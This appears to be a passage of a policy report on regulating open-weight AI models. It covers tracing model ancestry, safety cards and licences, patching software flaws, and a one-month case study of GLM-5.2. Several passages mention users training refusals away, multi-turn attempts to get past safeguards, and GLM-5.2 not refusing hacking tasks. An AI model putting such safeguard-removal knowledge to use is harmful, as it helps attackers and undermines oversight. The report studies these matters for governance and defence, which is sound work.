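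Reports of flaws are easier to verify for open models than for closed ones. If someone finds that a prompt makes GLM-5.2 leak data, a regulator can download the same weights and try the prompt. The developer of a closed model may have changed it by then. Incidents are harder to verify, because investigators must first establish which model the attacker used, and the logs may exist only on the attacker's machine.

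The channel also needs rules on secrecy. The old version of an open-weight model remains vulnerable forever, but a few weeks of confidential warning would still let hosts and companies replace it or add a filter.

### Tracing a model's ancestry

A regulator can warn the right people only if it knows which models descend from which. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to work this out from public information on Hugging Face. They collected data on 2,142,823 models in October 2025 and identified about a million links between an original model and a version derived from it by fine-tuning, merging, compression or similar means. They then traced 133,812 descendants of 1,916 models whose licences restricted harmful uses.

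The restrictions soon vanished from the documentation. Xu and colleagues fitted a curve with a half-life of 1.31 steps:

R(h) ∝ 2^(−h/1.31)

R(h) is the share of models that still show a restriction h steps after the original. On this curve, about 41% of the remaining evidence disappears at each step. Xu and colleagues also measured how often the public record was sufficient to tell whether any restriction applied. It was sufficient for only 38% of models one step from the original. The share rose above half at some of the next few steps, then fell to 26% after six steps and 9% after seven.

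The restrictions may still be legally binding on those models, but nobody can tell from the public record. Less licence information is lost in ordinary software. In a comparison with Python software packages, the packages' restrictions weakened over the first two steps and then mostly levelled off. Python packages list their dependencies in a machine-readable form, whereas someone who fine-tunes a model has to choose to record where it came from.

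Xu and colleagues simulated two kinds of rule that a repository could adopt. The first would make a version with no licence information inherit its ancestors' restrictions. Enforcing it for fewer than half the affected models did not change the number of steps for which the record stayed usable, partly because many of those models had no ancestor with a known licence. The second would require every version to declare its status, and the repository would treat versions of unknown status as restricted. With 75% enforcement of this rule, the record stayed usable for about 20 steps on average, up from seven.

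The gain is partly artificial, because an undocumented model is called "restricted" without anyone establishing whether it is. A repository could instead require uploaders to name the parent model, and could keep that record permanently, whatever later publishers write. Xu and colleagues recommend such registries. Honest uploaders could easily comply, and investigators would know where to look first when a family of models has a flaw.

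Dishonest uploaders could name the wrong parent model. Researchers can sometimes detect this from the weights, and comparing two models takes little computation, according to Casper and colleagues. An investigator could therefore usefully compare one harmful model with five suspected parents. Tracing the parentage of every model on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and current methods struggle with models merged from several parents. Developers can also build a watermark into a model so that others can recognise its output, but fine-tuning or compressing the model can make the watermark undetectable.

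### Safety cards, use policies and licences

After surveying Hugging Face documentation, Chae and colleagues proposed replacing today's loose collection of documents with a safety card that describes the model, a standard policy on how people may use it, and a licence that makes the policy binding. They presented the proposal at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

The safety card would include much of the information that the weights don't reveal. Developers would name the base model and any other models that generated training data, judged answers or influenced refusals. They would describe the safety training and report how the model responds to direct harmful requests, role-play and repeated attempts over several messages to get past its refusals. They would also report how little effort it took to bypass the safeguards, and provide a contact for safety concerns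 and a procedure for disclosing flaws. Anyone who publishes a modified version would have to update the card and repeat the safety tests after significant changes.

The card's tick-box for training compute would be especially useful to European regulators. It records whether training took less than 10^25 operations, between 10^25 and 10^26, or more. Moonshot could fill it in for Kimi K3 without revealing the number of training tokens, and the public would know whether K3 was above the EU threshold.

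The card is weaker on dangerous capabilities. Its examples of subjects to test include medical advice, self-harm and child safety, but not biological weapons. Numerical test results are optional. The card mostly records whether a model refuses harmful requests, which matters less once users can train the refusals away. Developers would also fill it in voluntarily and report on themselves. Legislators who adopted the card should have it include results from tests on a version of the model with the refusals removed.

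Chae and colleagues base their licence on Apache 2.0, the most common licence for open-weight models. It covers models and their outputs instead of software, requires modified versions to carry a model card, and attaches Meta's use policy for Llama 4. The developer could end the licence of anyone who seriously breached the policy. The BigCode project's coding models provide a precedent. According to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023), anyone sharing a modified version had to pass on similar restrictions and provide a model card at least as good as the original.

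The legal basis for enforcing a use policy is uncertain. A use policy imposes duties, so users normally have to accept it or at least have clear notice of it. An open-source licence mainly gives permission, so people can use the software without actively agreeing to the licence. American courts are often unwilling to enforce terms that a website merely links to. Chae and colleagues suggest asking people to acknowledge the safety information before they download a model. That would help with the official copy, but not when people get the weights from someone else.

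Copyright may not let a developer enforce its use policy after releasing the weights. A licence normally works because using the work without permission would infringe copyright, which protects works of human authorship. An automated process produces the weights, so Chae and colleagues think they are less likely than software to qualify, though no court has settled the question. Their licence therefore also refers to the developer's "other rights". If the developer has no such rights, it can enforce the policy only against people who agreed to it as a contract. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) adds that a developer may be unable to sue people who got the model from someone else, and that those who passed it on have no duty to act against them.

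The proposal also conflicts with open-source principles, which allow no limits on use. If a developer publishes a model under Apache 2.0 and posts a separate use policy, as Alibaba does with Qwen, the licence probably prevails. Putting the policy in the licence would remove the contradiction, but the licence would no longer be open source. The developer could also lose the EU's exemption, which allows only proportionate restrictions on seriously harmful uses. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) finds no consensus on how open-source principles should apply to weights.

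Even a legally sound licence would mainly influence people who intend to obey the law. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* expects businesses to comply because breaking the terms would expose them to legal risk. A bank's lawyers will read the policy, and a clear one may stop the bank from using a model for a purpose its developer never tested. Losing a licence will not deter someone planning to attack a hospital's network, who already risks prison. To enforce the licence, the developer would have to discover the breach, identify the person and find a court with power over them.

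Licences and use policies are useful as instructions and warnings. They also give repositories clear grounds for removing model versions built for fraud or abuse. But a regulator should not count them as a safeguard when deciding whether a model is safe to publish.

### Repairing what attackers could exploit

If copies will remain in circulation, society can also make them less useful to attackers by repairing the software flaws they could help exploit. Krikorian argues that the real shortage is of people to check and repair flaws. By late May 2026, Anthropic had used early access to Mythos Preview to disclose 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, but developers had patched only 97, about 6%. Most of the flaws could not be used in an attack as they stood, but the backlog shows that finding flaws faster is of limited help without money and staff to fix them. The Firefox team, which has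 both, repaired 271 flaws in a single release.

Preventing biological misuse requires different defences, such as requiring companies that make custom DNA to screen orders. These measures help against misuse of any model, including closed models and those whose developers ignore the law. But the public doesn't learn from them how a developer trained or tested its model, so they can only complement disclosure duties.

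### GLM-5.2 one month after release

Z.AI published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 under the permissive MIT licence. CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. By 16 July, a regulator's position would have been roughly this:

| What a regulator might want | Possible after a month? |
|---|---|
| To know how well the model hacks and how often it refuses | Yes. CAISI had finished its tests on 8 July |
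| To know what it can do with its refusals removed | Yes, by fine-tuning a copy |
| To know what data and how much compute Z.AI used | Only from Z.AI |
| To know what Z.AI tested before release and who approved it | Only from Z.AI |
| To know who is using it | In part, from hosts |
| To correct or withdraw it | Only on services and sites that obey the order |

A regulator's powers over Z.AI would depend on the regulator's jurisdiction. In the EU, Z.AI would have to provide a summary of the training data and a copyright policy. If training took more than 10^25 operations, Z.AI would also have to give the European Commission its risk assessment and test results. The Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August, so it would have had to wait another 17 days, but it could act immediately on a model published today. California could require a summary of the training data under Assembly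 Bill 2013, but the state's frontier law probably would not apply, because its compute threshold is higher than the EU's.

Neither the regulator nor Z.AI could have recalled the model. The MIT licence contains no use policy, so Z.AI had no terms to enforce against someone who used the model for hacking, and anyone could lawfully set up another download site. Ordering European or American hosts to remove the model would have reduced access, but it might also have hurt defenders, since Hugging Face relied on GLM-5.2 that July to investigate the attack on its network.

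The regulator could still have used what it learned to prepare for Z.AI's next model. Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 less than two months after GLM-5.2 came out and held back the weights for another two weeks. A regulator with CAISI's July results had time to ask Z.AI to explain, before it released the new weights, what it had done about the hacking tasks that GLM-5.2 never refused.
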